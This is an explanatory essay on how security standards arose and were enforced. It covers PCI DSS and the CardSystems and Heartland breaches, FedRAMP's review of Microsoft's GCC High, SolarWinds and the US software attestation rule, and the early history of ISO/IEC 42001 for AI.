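Banks, not Visa, issue cards and sign up shops, under contracts with Visa that oblige them to make their merchants comply with its rules. *PCI DSS and Card Brands*, a guide by the law firm Manatt, explains that a merchant that breaks the rules can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft chain Michaels Stores, told Congress in March 2009 that a retailer like his could not survive without taking Visa. Visa could therefore impose its rules without help from legislators.

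Visa also offered the largest American merchants $20 million in incentives to comply. About 90% of large merchants had shown compliance by the time of that hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). The largest merchants, which spent up to $18 million a year on compliance, had to bring in an approved assessor, while smaller ones could attest to their own compliance. Visa sorts merchants into levels by the number of Visa transactions they handle, and in 2004 it gave Level 3 merchants a self-assessment questionnaire.

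Who paid for fraud depended on where it happened. Suppose a thief used a stolen card number to buy a $500 television. Federal law limited the cardholder's loss to $50, and the card companies' own policies usually reduced it to nothing. The bank that issued the card generally took the loss if the thief used a counterfeit card in a shop that had followed the rules, while the merchant took it if the thief bought the television online. After a data breach, Visa let the issuing banks recover counterfeit losses and some of their expenses from the bank that had brought the breached company into the card system.

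Retailers thought PCI DSS was largely a way to move these costs onto them. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation told the 2009 hearing that his group had proposed a simpler remedy two years earlier. Merchants would keep only an authorisation code and a shortened receipt for each sale, so thieves would find no card numbers to steal. By his account, the card industry dismissed the idea without discussing its merits. Visa replied that it did not require merchants to keep full card numbers. Jones said merchants needed the numbers to find receipts when customers disputed charges, and lost the money if they couldn't. Hogan was speaking for the companies that paid for compliance, but his proposal would have removed from merchants' systems the card numbers that much of PCI DSS is designed to protect.

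### CardSystems

CardSystems Solutions, a company of 115 people, processed card payments for about 110,000 merchants. In spring 2005, MasterCard and a few issuing banks noticed a small pattern of fraud. They traced it to Merrick Bank, which served the affected merchants, and then to CardSystems, where a hidden program was exporting card data. The breach potentially exposed 40 million accounts, and the thieves definitely took data on at least 200,000, according to the House Committee on Financial Services' *Credit Card Data Processing* (2006), the record of a July 2005 hearing. The intruder had planted the program in September 2004, SC Media reported in *CardSystems CEO testifies before House subcommittee*.

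Cable & Wireless, an assessor on Visa's approved list, had audited CardSystems in late 2003 and found it compliant. Visa accepted the result in June 2004, according to *Written Testimony of John M. Perry* (Perry, 2005), by CardSystems' chief executive. But the assessor had missed that CardSystems had been storing forbidden card data since 1998, which violated one of Visa's clearest rules. CardSystems had chosen and paid the assessor, as service providers do for SOC 2, though nothing shows that this caused the mistake. Visa suspended Cable & Wireless and told it to recheck its earlier assessments.

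Visa and American Express also announced they would stop doing business with CardSystems. Perry told Congress that his company faced "imminent extinction" for having come forward, and that others would now have less reason to report a breach. He had a point, because an industry can't learn from breaches that companies hide. But CardSystems found the program only after MasterCard asked about suspicious charges, so the card companies did not depend entirely on voluntary reports.

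The text of PCI DSS was already six months old when the CardSystems breach became public, and Visa's own rules had been compulsory for about four years. The breach therefore did not produce the mandate, although the dates are close. Schneier on Security's *CardSystems Exposes 40 Million Identities* (2005) reports that MasterCard disclosed the breach on 17 June 2005 and that companies had until 30 June to comply with PCI DSS.

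### Heartland

Heartland Payment Systems was much larger, processing about $80 billion a year for more than 250,000 clients. In late 2007 intruders got in through a web form by SQL injection, which means entering text that the site's database runs as a command. The faulty code was about eight years old. The intruders spent almost six months working their way from the corporate network to the separate payment network, where they installed software that copied card data as it passed through.

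Assessors had certified Heartland as compliant several times while the flaw was there, according to *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), an account published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. After the breach came to light, the company lost half its market value and spent more than $32 million on legal fees, settlements and other early costs, Bank Systems & Technology reported.

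PCI DSS may also have had a gap. It required companies to encrypt card data sent over public networks but not private ones, and the thieves put their software where the rules allowed unencrypted data (American Banker, *Heartland Breach Highlights Processing's New Data Risks*, 2009).

### Was any breached company compliant?

Bob Russo, who ran the PCI council, told the 2009 hearing that the council had never found a breached company to be fully compliant at the time of the breach. In *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland*, the blogger Dissent (2009) quoted Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk officer, as saying that Heartland had passed its assessment but then lacked "ongoing vigilance".

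SC Media's *Change of heart* reports that Heartland passed its PCI DSS assessment only days before thieves began taking data. Visa and MasterCard maintained that something had changed after the assessment. When Congress asked what had changed, Visa cited a confidentiality agreement and suggested asking Heartland. Others did not accept the claim, including a panellist at a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2015) conference, who said that Heartland had been compliant when it was breached.

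Whatever changed in those days, the flaw in the web form was years old. Either it violated PCI DSS, and several assessments had wrongly found Heartland compliant, or the standard did not cover a flaw that thieves could use. In either case, Heartland's clients could not rely on its certification. The supermarket chain Hannaford was certified on 28 February 2008, one day after it learned that criminals were selling card numbers stolen from its network.

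Russo's claim is hard to test because PCI DSS then had more than 225 detailed requirements. An investigator who knows that thieves got in will keep looking for the gap they used, and a successful break-in almost guarantees there is one. The claim is therefore nearly true by definition. It would be informative only if companies without a breach usually passed an equally strict inspection.

Many probably would not. Verizon, which both assesses companies and investigates breaches, reported in 2020 that only about 28% of the organisations it had checked the year before were meeting every requirement. Suppose that compliance offered no protection at all. About 72% of breached companies would then be non-compliant anyway, and the chance that 20 in a row would be is:

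0.72²⁰ ≈ 0.0014, or about one in 700

A long unbroken record would therefore be good evidence for Russo's side if investigators were no stricter with breached companies than assessors were with the rest, but they probably were stricter. A fair test would have the same people inspect both groups without knowing which companies had been breached. Even then, compliant companies might be breached less often simply because they have more competent security staff.

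The evidence the card industry gave Congress was much weaker. Asked how he knew the standard worked, Russo cited historically low fraud rates. But Visa and others had also been improving the software that blocks suspicious charges, which would lower fraud even if breaches were just as common. He also cited a Verizon finding that 95% of breached companies had not been effectively monitoring access to their networks. This suggests that monitoring matters, but the figure means little unless we know how many companies that were not breached had the same weakness.

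### How the rules changed

Some revisions clearly followed observed attacks. In 2007, investigators told the council that insecure wireless networks were central to a number of breaches, and version 1.2 tightened the wireless rules in October 2008. Two years earlier, version 1.1 had required merchants to review their online applications, according to Worldpay's *PCI DSS history*. Version 4.0 came out in March 2022 and became compulsory in March 2024, according to van Oosten's *The History of PCI Security*. It added controls on the scripts that run on online payment pages, which thieves had been altering to copy card numbers as shoppers typed them.

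The response to thefts of data in transit was slower. Hannaford had announced such a theft in early 2008, and Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, thought the industry should have understood the technique within weeks. Instead, criminals used it many more times before the Heartland breach. Carr suspected that competition and concern for clients' privacy kept assessors from sharing what they knew. Heartland then helped set up a group where payment processors could share information about attacks in confidence. Companies handling about 85% of the industry's merchant transactions joined.

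Carr also wanted companies to encrypt card data along its entire route. Russo said that merchants considered this too expensive, and that none of the more than 350 organisations that commented on the standard in 2007 had asked for it. But Michaels had spent three years asking to send its bank encrypted data, though it had not joined the council or taken the request there. Version 4.0 of the standard still requires encryption only over open, public networks.

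Card fraud was nonetheless unusually easy to learn from. Fraudulent charges were frequent enough for MasterCard to spot a pattern and trace it to one small company, whereas rare catastrophes don't produce that much data. Fraud losses were also small enough, at five cents per $100 of sales, for the industry to absorb while it corrected its rules, and even Heartland survived its breach. The card companies could see what was going wrong from their transaction records and use their contracts to make others change.

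Britain's switch to chip-and-PIN cards shows how much people could learn from these records. Losses on card transactions fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to figures read out at the 2009 hearing. But counterfeit fraud against British customers rose by 46% between 2006 and 2007, because criminals had started using stolen card details in countries that did not yet have chip cards.

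## FedRAMP: security approval for US government cloud services

The card companies could enforce PCI DSS because few merchants or processors could survive without them. The US government can also set conditions for its suppliers, because it is such a large customer. In December 2011 it created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to approve cloud services for its agencies. A cloud service runs on the supplier's computers and the customer uses it over the internet, so an agency that moves its email to the cloud trusts the supplier with its correspondence.

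### Ending duplicate reviews

Before FedRAMP, each agency checked a cloud service for itself. The programme's designers thought this wasteful, because a provider usually runs one shared system with the same protections for every customer. *Proposed Security Assessment & Authorization for U.S. Government Cloud Computing* (2010), a draft from the General Services Administration, which now runs FedRAMP, says agencies interpreted the same security law differently. Some added conflicting requirements that no single system could meet. The draft proposed to "authorize once, use many". Its overview mentions "new risks" from cloud computing but no incident.

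FedRAMP's founding memorandum, *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011), does not cite a breach either. VanRoekel wrote that FedRAMP would reduce duplicated work and speed the move to the cloud, which he expected to cut costs dramatically.

Two famous break-ins from about this time are unlikely to have prompted FedRAMP. Google disclosed in January 2010 that hackers had attacked it, and in 2011 intruders stole secret keys used by the login devices of the security company RSA. The team that wrote the November 2010 draft had by then been working for 18 months, so it started around May 2009, before Google's disclosure, and it published the draft before the RSA theft.

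FedRAMP's text was therefore not reactive, and only partly anticipatory, because the main motive was efficiency. The mandate came in the same memorandum, which required agencies to use FedRAMP for all their cloud services. This is more evidence against the weak form of the belief, although the government was imposing a purchasing rule on itself, as it did with the Orange Book.

### How a service gets approved

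The provider starts with a baseline, a list of security controls from a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The baseline depends on how much harm a breach could do. At the "high" level, a breach could do severe or catastrophic harm to an agency's operations, assets or people.

An accredited outside assessor then checks the controls. As in SOC 2, the provider hires and pays the assessor. An official at an agency that wants the service reads the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the official signs an authorisation and the agency can start using the service. The file then goes to FedRAMP's office for a final review. Once it passes, other agencies can reuse the assessment, but each must still sign its own authorisation. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024)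 requires each agency to presume that the assessment is adequate unless it can show a need for more security or a serious deficiency in the file.

FedRAMP originally offered a second route, through a joint board of officials from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration. The central team could not keep up with demand, so many agencies did their own reviews and sent the results to FedRAMP afterwards.

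On this agency route, the central review comes after the first agency has started using the product. FedRAMP also lists the product as "in process" on its public marketplace, which helps the provider find more customers. Even the 2011 memorandum gave agencies two years to bring their existing cloud services up to the new requirements.

### Five years reviewing GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. In March 2026, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed GCC High's FedRAMP review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

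The Justice Department adopted GCC High first. Some of its officials worried about who might see court and law enforcement records in the cloud, but its specialists thought the product was secure enough. After an outside assessment and the department's own review, Melinda Rogers, then deputy chief information officer, authorised it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP received the application in April.

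FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Suppose one server decrypts an email to scan it for viruses, then sends it on unencrypted. An intruder on the network between that server and the next could read the email, however good the encryption was elsewhere. A diagram would reveal the gap, but a general description of the company's encryption might not.

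Microsoft said diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with its email system, Exchange Online. Months later, the company sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption took place. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail.

John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams. That is a fair complaint about the early requests, but FedRAMP later supplied a template, and reviewers said the diagrams were still inadequate. The age of the software may be a better explanation. Microsoft had built its cloud on decades-old code, and two people who had worked on cloud services for federal customers said even the company's own engineers had struggled to map it.

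The assessors apparently had doubts too. A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because assessors might not want to criticise a paying client in an official report. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and stands by its recommendation of GCC High. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions, so the claim rests largely on the reviewer's word. If the reviewer is right, agencies were relying on official reports that were more favourable than the assessors' real opinions.

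In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. His staff had held 18 technical sessions with the company and spent 480 hours on the review over three years, which is only about 12 working weeks for one person.

### Too widely used to refuse

By then the Justice Department also had a stake in the outcome, because removing GCC High would have been expensive and difficult, and officials there thought it was an improvement on the government's old data centres. At a meeting that December, Rogers sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessors' findings because it accredited them.

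Other agencies had adopted GCC High too, taking the Justice Department's authorisation as a sign that it met federal standards. Microsoft also sold it to Boeing and other defence contractors, which had to use cloud services that met FedRAMP's requirements. Some contractors began to worry that they were breaking the rules, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in summer 2024. His team put aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. It reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and the meeting software Teams, but found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

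FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. The team had written that refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H" and thought it was better to approve the product with conditions. FedRAMP attached a report that listed the deficiencies and warned agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft disputes this account. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the executive in charge of Office 365 engineering, called the reporting "flawed" and said GCC High had passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". He added that authorisations normally come with a list of items still to fix. This is true, but it's hard to call the review exhaustive when the final team examined two services and lacked confidence in GCC High as a whole. Microsoft also told ProPublica that FedRAMP had never shared the team's negative findings with it. Bergin called the findings "pretty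 damning" when a reporter read them to him.

GCC High may be secure. ProPublica does not report any break-in through the gaps that worried the reviewers, and poor documentation does not prove that security is poor. But in 2025 the Justice Department learned from ProPublica that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the department's systems, although the department generally barred foreigners from such work. Microsoft says it had told Justice officials about foreign engineers before 2020, but concedes that its written security plan did not mention them. It has since ended the practice in government systems.

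FedRAMP's rules were more than eight years old when GCC High arrived, so the government had not waited for a disaster to write them. But a review can still come too late for reviewers to refuse a service, because each new customer makes refusal more disruptive without making the product safer. Refusing GCC High in April 2020 would mainly have affected one department. By late 2024, it would have disrupted several agencies and part of the defence industry, and the reviewers could point only to risks they were unable to measure. One remedy would be to limit how many agencies may adopt a service before the central review is finished.

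### What the 2023 email theft changed

In May and June 2023, during the GCC High review, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials on Microsoft's cloud. According to ProPublica, they got into GCC, a cheaper government version of Office 365 that FedRAMP had already authorised. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board, a body of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents, concluded that the theft was preventable.

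When someone logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The email server checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, so they could make their own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But it was still valid, and a flaw let tokens signed with it open government mailboxes too. When the board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key.

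The State Department discovered the theft because it had paid for a premium licence that included logs of each access to a mailbox. Customers with cheaper licences did not have those logs. The board also found that government security rules did not consistently require good practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. A service could therefore pass an honest FedRAMP assessment and still be vulnerable to this attack, so the theft is evidence of a gap in the standard as well as a failure by Microsoft.

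The board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine old approvals, set up a technical advisory group, and carry out special reviews in high-impact cases. It also wanted providers to give access logs to customers at no extra charge. Four months later, in July 2024, the White House replaced the 2011 memorandum with one that created an advisory group and allowed special reviews.

It is not certain that the theft prompted these two changes, though they look like reactions to it. Congress had already ordered new guidance in the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which FedRAMP (2022) dates to 23 December 2022, five months before the theft began. One member of the review board also represented the White House budget office, which issued the memorandum, so either body could have taken ideas from the other. The theft may have given officials an occasion to adopt proposals they already had.

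The theft also briefly made FedRAMP firmer on GCC High. Conrad told ProPublica that after a call from the White House that summer, he believed he had its support to hold Microsoft to the same standards as everyone else. He ended the review within months. The 2024 memorandum then said that FedRAMP should "consistently assess and validate" providers' encryption schemes. Five months later, FedRAMP approved GCC High without the diagrams.

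The new memorandum also did not stop agencies from using a product before its final review. It allows trial authorisations of up to twelve months, or longer if the provider is still working towards full approval. Providers still choose and pay their assessors.

### Faster approval with a smaller staff

FedRAMP's largest reform was a response to delay. FedRAMP (2025), the programme's own review of the fiscal year that began in October 2024, describes a programme that had been in crisis, with final approvals taking more than a year, nearly 90 services waiting, and only a little over 350 approved in 13 years. By December 2024, clearing this backlog was the overriding priority. FedRAMP's governing board let the final review focus on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, "instead of FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk". GCC High received its approval that month.

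In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which has providers supply measurable evidence, much of it automated, instead of long written descriptions of their controls. For example, a provider might send regular data on how many accounts require a second proof of identity, rather than a paragraph about its login policy. This evidence is harder to pad and easier to update. It would help less with a problem like GCC High's, where reviewers did not know the routes the data took and so could not tell what to measure.

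The programme had to do this with less money and far fewer people. Its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million in fiscal 2025, with $10 million planned for 2026, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). It lost about 50 people that year and was down to 20 in July, then recovered to 28 by September. It still approved 131 services through the old process that year and cut the final review to under 30 days.

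Former staff told ProPublica that FedRAMP had become little more than a rubber stamp. The narrower purpose of the review is better evidence for this than its speed, since some of the services had been waiting for a long time and FedRAMP had moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. The 2024 memorandum called for an expert programme that could test providers' claims, but the General Services Administration told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Agencies make that decision, but they often lack the staff for a thorough review and so depend on the provider and the assessor it pays.

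FedRAMP released the full rules for 20x in June 2026 and declared in *Propelling Change* (2026) that the redesign was no longer just a pilot. It now calls its approvals certifications and sorts them into classes, with Class C close to the old "moderate" level and Class D to "high". In November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that the AI search company Perplexity had received the first full Class C certification under the new rules. Nearly 100 other products were in the process, including some from Anthropic. No product had a Class D certification under 20x, and FedRAMP had not published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot until October, according to its log of changes, FedRAMP (2026). The redesign has therefore not yet been tried on services as sensitive as GCC High.

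The 2022 Act lapses in December 2027 unless Congress renews it. Virginia congressman James Walkinshaw wants lawmakers to use the renewal to consider whether FedRAMP has enough technical staff. He said of the certifications that "it's not about numbers" in a July 2026 speech reported by MeriTalk.

Some products received 20x certifications during the pilot, before the full rules existed. OpenAI's ChatGPT has one at Class C. FedRAMP says agencies already use these products widely, though it admits it lacks the data to show this. If a later review finds a serious fault in one of them, FedRAMP will again have to weigh the fault against the disruption of withdrawing a product that agencies depend on.

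## SolarWinds and the US secure software attestation

Agencies install a lot of commercial software on their own machines, in addition to using the cloud services that FedRAMP covers. In December 2020 they learned that Russia's foreign intelligence service had got into several of their networks through a routine update to one of these products, Orion. Agencies used Orion, made by the Texas company SolarWinds, to monitor and manage their networks.

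Software companies turn source code into a finished program on build machines, then add a digital signature so that customers can tell a genuine update from a fake. The intruders broke into SolarWinds' build machines. Krebs on Security (2021) described how they tested a tool for inserting a back door into Orion during the build. SolarWinds then signed the compromised software and sent it out as an ordinary update. The signature was genuine, but it proved only that the update came from SolarWinds. Customers who installed it promptly were following standard security advice.

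Nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, though the intruders later exploited only a small share of them. SolarWinds first dated the break-in to September 2019, but its chief executive later put it as early as January of that year, as GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) records. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, detected the intrusion in November 2020, more than a year after even the later of those dates. On 13 December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to act.

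### A standard that left out the build machines

By then the government had a voluntary standard for writing secure software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released the first version of its Secure Software Development Framework on 23 April 2020, almost eight months before CISA's order. The framework lists practices, such as checking code for vulnerabilities and protecting it from tampering, and gives examples of how to carry them out.

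NIST had published a draft of the framework in 2019, with comments due by 5 August. By 2020, Steve Lipner, the critic of the Orange Book, was running SAFECode, an industry group that helped with the framework. He wrote that planning had begun more than two years earlier, so SolarWinds cannot have prompted the text. The text was anticipatory with respect to an attack of this kind on the government. But Lipner described it as bringing together two decades of lessons about software security, some of which must have come from earlier attacks.

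The first version also had no practice for securing build machines, where the intruders got in. Dodson, Souppaya and Scarfone (2020) stated in *Mitigating the Risk of Software Vulnerabilities* that securing "the development infrastructure or pipeline itself" was out of scope. One of their examples suggests a policy for protecting developers' workstations and code stores, but a supplier could have adopted the whole framework in April 2020 and still left its build machines poorly guarded.

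NIST closed the gap after the attack. The change log in Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, shows that a new practice on securing development environments first appeared in a September 2021 draft, nine months after the attack was discovered. An appendix maps this practice to clauses of a presidential order issued in May 2021. The timing and the close match with the order are strong evidence that this revision, unlike the original text, was a response to SolarWinds.

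### From discovery to repeal

President Biden signed the order, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, on 12 May 2021. It required NIST to issue guidance on the security of the software supply chain and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies follow it. SolarWinds was one of several recent attacks. Microsoft had disclosed attacks on its Exchange email servers in March, and ransomware had shut down a major fuel pipeline days before the signing. Of the three, only SolarWinds involved a supplier's build machines, which are the first subject of the order's clauses on software.

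The order also directed the new Cyber Safety Review Board to review SolarWinds first. The board instead began with a flaw in a widely used logging program. It later investigated the theft of officials' email from Microsoft's cloud, but it never published a report on SolarWinds. The government therefore wrote its requirements without the SolarWinds inquiry it had ordered.

The mandate was reactive, though agencies might eventually have asked suppliers about the framework without SolarWinds. Lipner predicted in April 2020 that the framework would influence how agencies bought software. GAO also reviewed 23 agencies in 2020 and found that none fully followed the recommended practices for managing supply-chain risks. But these were reasons for gradual change, and they probably wouldn't have produced a rule for every agency within two years.

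In September 2022, OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022; M-22-18) allowed agencies to use new software, or major new versions of existing software, only if the producer attested that it followed practices from NIST's guidance. The months in the table run from CISA's order of 13 December 2020.

| Date | Event | Months after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2020 | NIST publishes the first version of the framework | 8 before |
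| 12 May 2021 | Biden signs the executive order | 5 |
| 4 February 2022 | NIST publishes the revised framework | 14 |
| 14 September 2022 | OMB requires attestations | 21 |
| 11 March 2024 | CISA and OMB release the common form | 39 |
| June 2024 | Agencies must have attestations for critical software | 42 |
| September 2024 | Agencies must have them for all other software covered | 45 |
| 23 January 2026 | OMB repeals the requirement | 61 |

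The mandate existed for 40 months, but suppliers of critical software had to comply for only the last 19 or so. Much of the delay was over the attestation form. OMB had given agencies until June 2023 to collect the first attestations. Two days before that deadline, OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023) postponed it until three months after the form had cleared a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law meant to limit how much paperwork the government imposes. CISA's draft of the form drew 110 sets of comments. The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024), which told the department's buyers how to apply the rule, has signatures dated 31 May 2024, just before collection was due.

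### What the supplier signed

The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed a statement that the company followed four practices set out in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024). The first was building software in secure environments, which meant separating them from one another, monitoring them and requiring more than a password to log in. The other three were using automated tools or similar methods to keep source code and outside components trustworthy, keeping records of where the code and components came from, and checking for vulnerabilities before each release.

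The supplier did not have to attach any evidence to the form, which CISA estimated would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, including time to gather the information. An agency could ask for supporting documents, such as a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. It could also require an outside assessment if the product was critical enough. Otherwise the agency relied on the supplier's word, which also covered future versions of the product until the supplier reported that its practices had changed. In a SOC 2 audit, the provider chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor is supposed to examine evidence before signing.

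The main safeguard was criminal law, because wilfully lying to the government is a federal offence. However, a company that was merely careless would have been hard to convict, because the signer attested only "to the best of my knowledge" that the company made a "good-faith effort" to keep its code trustworthy and kept records "to the greatest extent feasible". A company that could not attest to a practice could still sell its software if it explained how it was managing the risk and filed a plan to fix the problem, and if the agency obtained an extension from OMB.

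The requirement also excluded free software and third-party components that a supplier had built into its product. OMB reasoned that the maker of the finished product was best placed to answer for what went into it.

### Would it have caught the attack?

If SolarWinds had received the final form in early 2020, checking its stored source code for vulnerabilities would not have found the back door, because the intruders' tool added it during the build. Records of where each component came from would have looked normal for the same reason.

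The commitment to secure build environments was much more relevant to the attack. If SolarWinds had strictly separated its systems and closely monitored them, the intruders would have found it harder to get in and stay hidden. But an agency would have learned from the attestation form only that an executive believed the company was doing this.

SolarWinds had already made public promises about its security in a website statement that described strong passwords, access controls and a secure development process. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its security chief, alleging that the statement was misleading and citing internal messages about weaknesses. SolarWinds denied the allegation. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024 but let the claims about the website statement proceed, and the commission dropped the suit in November 2025. No court decided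 whether the statement was false, but the dispute shows how little a customer can learn from a supplier's description of its own security, and how long it can take to challenge one.

A more direct check would be to build the program twice, on separate systems with different administrators, and compare the results. If an intruder had altered only one build, the two would not match. SolarWinds adopted a method like this after the attack, but the form did not require it. The attestation targeted the right weakness and might have led some suppliers to fix it, but it would probably not have revealed an intrusion that the supplier had missed.

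The Biden administration tried to strengthen the attestation requirement in its last week. Its January 2025 order would have required suppliers to submit evidence with their attestations and CISA to check a sample. President Trump removed those provisions in June but kept the basic requirement, leaving it unclear for several months whether the requirement would survive.

### "Unproven and burdensome"

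OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), or M-26-05, revoked both earlier memorandums on 23 January 2026. OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the attestation process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also objected that the process had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware.

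SAFECode, Lipner's group, replied that it had not found attestation especially burdensome. It argued that a company with a mature security programme would already be following the practices and would only have to say so. SAFECode objected instead that the form covered too little of NIST's framework. It also pointed out that one attestation had been valid for the whole government, whereas separate requirements from each agency would make suppliers spend time on custom paperwork instead of security.

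Lipner is an unlikely defender of government criteria, given his view of the Orange Book. But SAFECode helped NIST with the framework and represents companies that take software security seriously. Its experience is little guide to that of a small supplier with no software security programme, for which the main expense would have been adopting the practices. The rule was meant to make such suppliers change, so that expense is a weak argument against it.

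OMB was fair to call the process "unproven", but it offered no evidence that the process had failed. In 2023 it had promised to start counting each agency's extensions, waivers and improvement plans within a year. Those figures would have given some idea of how many suppliers fell short and whether they were catching up, but the repeal memorandum cites none of them. Nineteen months was also a short time to show an effect on attacks as rare as the one on SolarWinds.

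The criticism that attestation was box-ticking is stronger, because the form required a signature but no proof. The obvious remedy is to require proof, as the January 2025 order would have done. Letting each agency set its own checks could produce better checks at agencies with good specialists, but hardly any at agencies without them. It also brings back the duplicated reviews that FedRAMP was set up to end.

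Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software, which must now include hardware, and must write their own policies for checking both. They may keep using the common form and NIST's framework, and may write contracts that entitle them to a bill of materials on request. For a cloud service, that list should cover the system actually running, as the law firm Covington explained in Inside Government Contracts. The version of the form in GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024) remains cleared until 31 March 2027.

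In *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein expected agencies to keep using the attestation in the short term and noted that a separate proposal to write software security into the government's purchasing regulations was still open. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* warned contractors that they could no longer rely on a single federal framework and would have to follow each agency's rules.

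The SSDF survived the repeal of the requirement to follow it. NIST had released a draft of the next version, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a month earlier. The change of administration, rather than any new incident or finding, explains the timing of the repeal. OMB had created the requirement by memorandum, so a new director could end it the same way, without a vote in Congress.

The European Union passed a binding law, which is harder to undo. The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU, whoever buys them. The European Commission proposed it on 15 September 2022, one day after OMB's mandate, and it entered into force on 10 December 2024. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting from 11 September 2026, and to meet its main security requirements from 11 December 2027, about seven years after the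 SolarWinds discovery. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, as under the American scheme, but they must keep technical documents that the authorities can inspect. The most serious violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. EU governments had asked the Commission to consider legislation on the security of connected devices on 2 December 2020, eleven days before the SolarWinds attack became public, so the attack does not explain the law's origin.

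## ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards for AI

The European Union also has a binding law for AI, the AI Act, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow did not exist when it passed in 2024. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, had already come out in December 2023, and OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft are among the companies now certified to it. It is a management system standard, so a company can meet it in full and still sell a model that behaves badly.

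### What prompted the international standard

Two private bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint committee on information technology. At a meeting in Russia in October 2017, delegates from 18 countries voted unanimously to set up a subcommittee on AI. According to IEC (2017), the delegates thought it was time to act because more products were using AI effectively, regulators had begun to take an interest, and there was "the possibility of new regulation". They also expected standards to help the public accept AI. They named no accident, and mentioned self-driving cars only as an example of AI in use.

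The subcommittee, SC 42, first met in Beijing in April 2018. At its Tokyo meeting in October 2019, it asked an advisory group to prepare the study that ISO's rules require before anyone can write a new management system standard. By September 2020 the standard was on SC 42's list of approved projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020). The plan justified work on AI by the size of the market, citing a forecast that 75% of business applications would use AI by 2021. It also raised the concern that other standards bodies might duplicate SC 42's work "despite our committee's head start".

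The original proposal for the standard comes closest to citing a harm. *ISO/IEC NP 5394 Information Technology*, the version that Britain's standards body, BSI, put out for comment, lists concerns including discrimination, automated decisions, opaque systems and safety. One example is an advertising system that does not show some job advertisements to women. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had reported a very similar pattern in 2015, with Google showing advertisements for highly paid jobs more often to simulated men than to simulated women. The proposal does not mention that experiment or any other case. It gives as much space to governments, which "already" intended to regulate AI and could base regulation on certification. Its proposers thought this would be more flexible than detailed rules for each sector.

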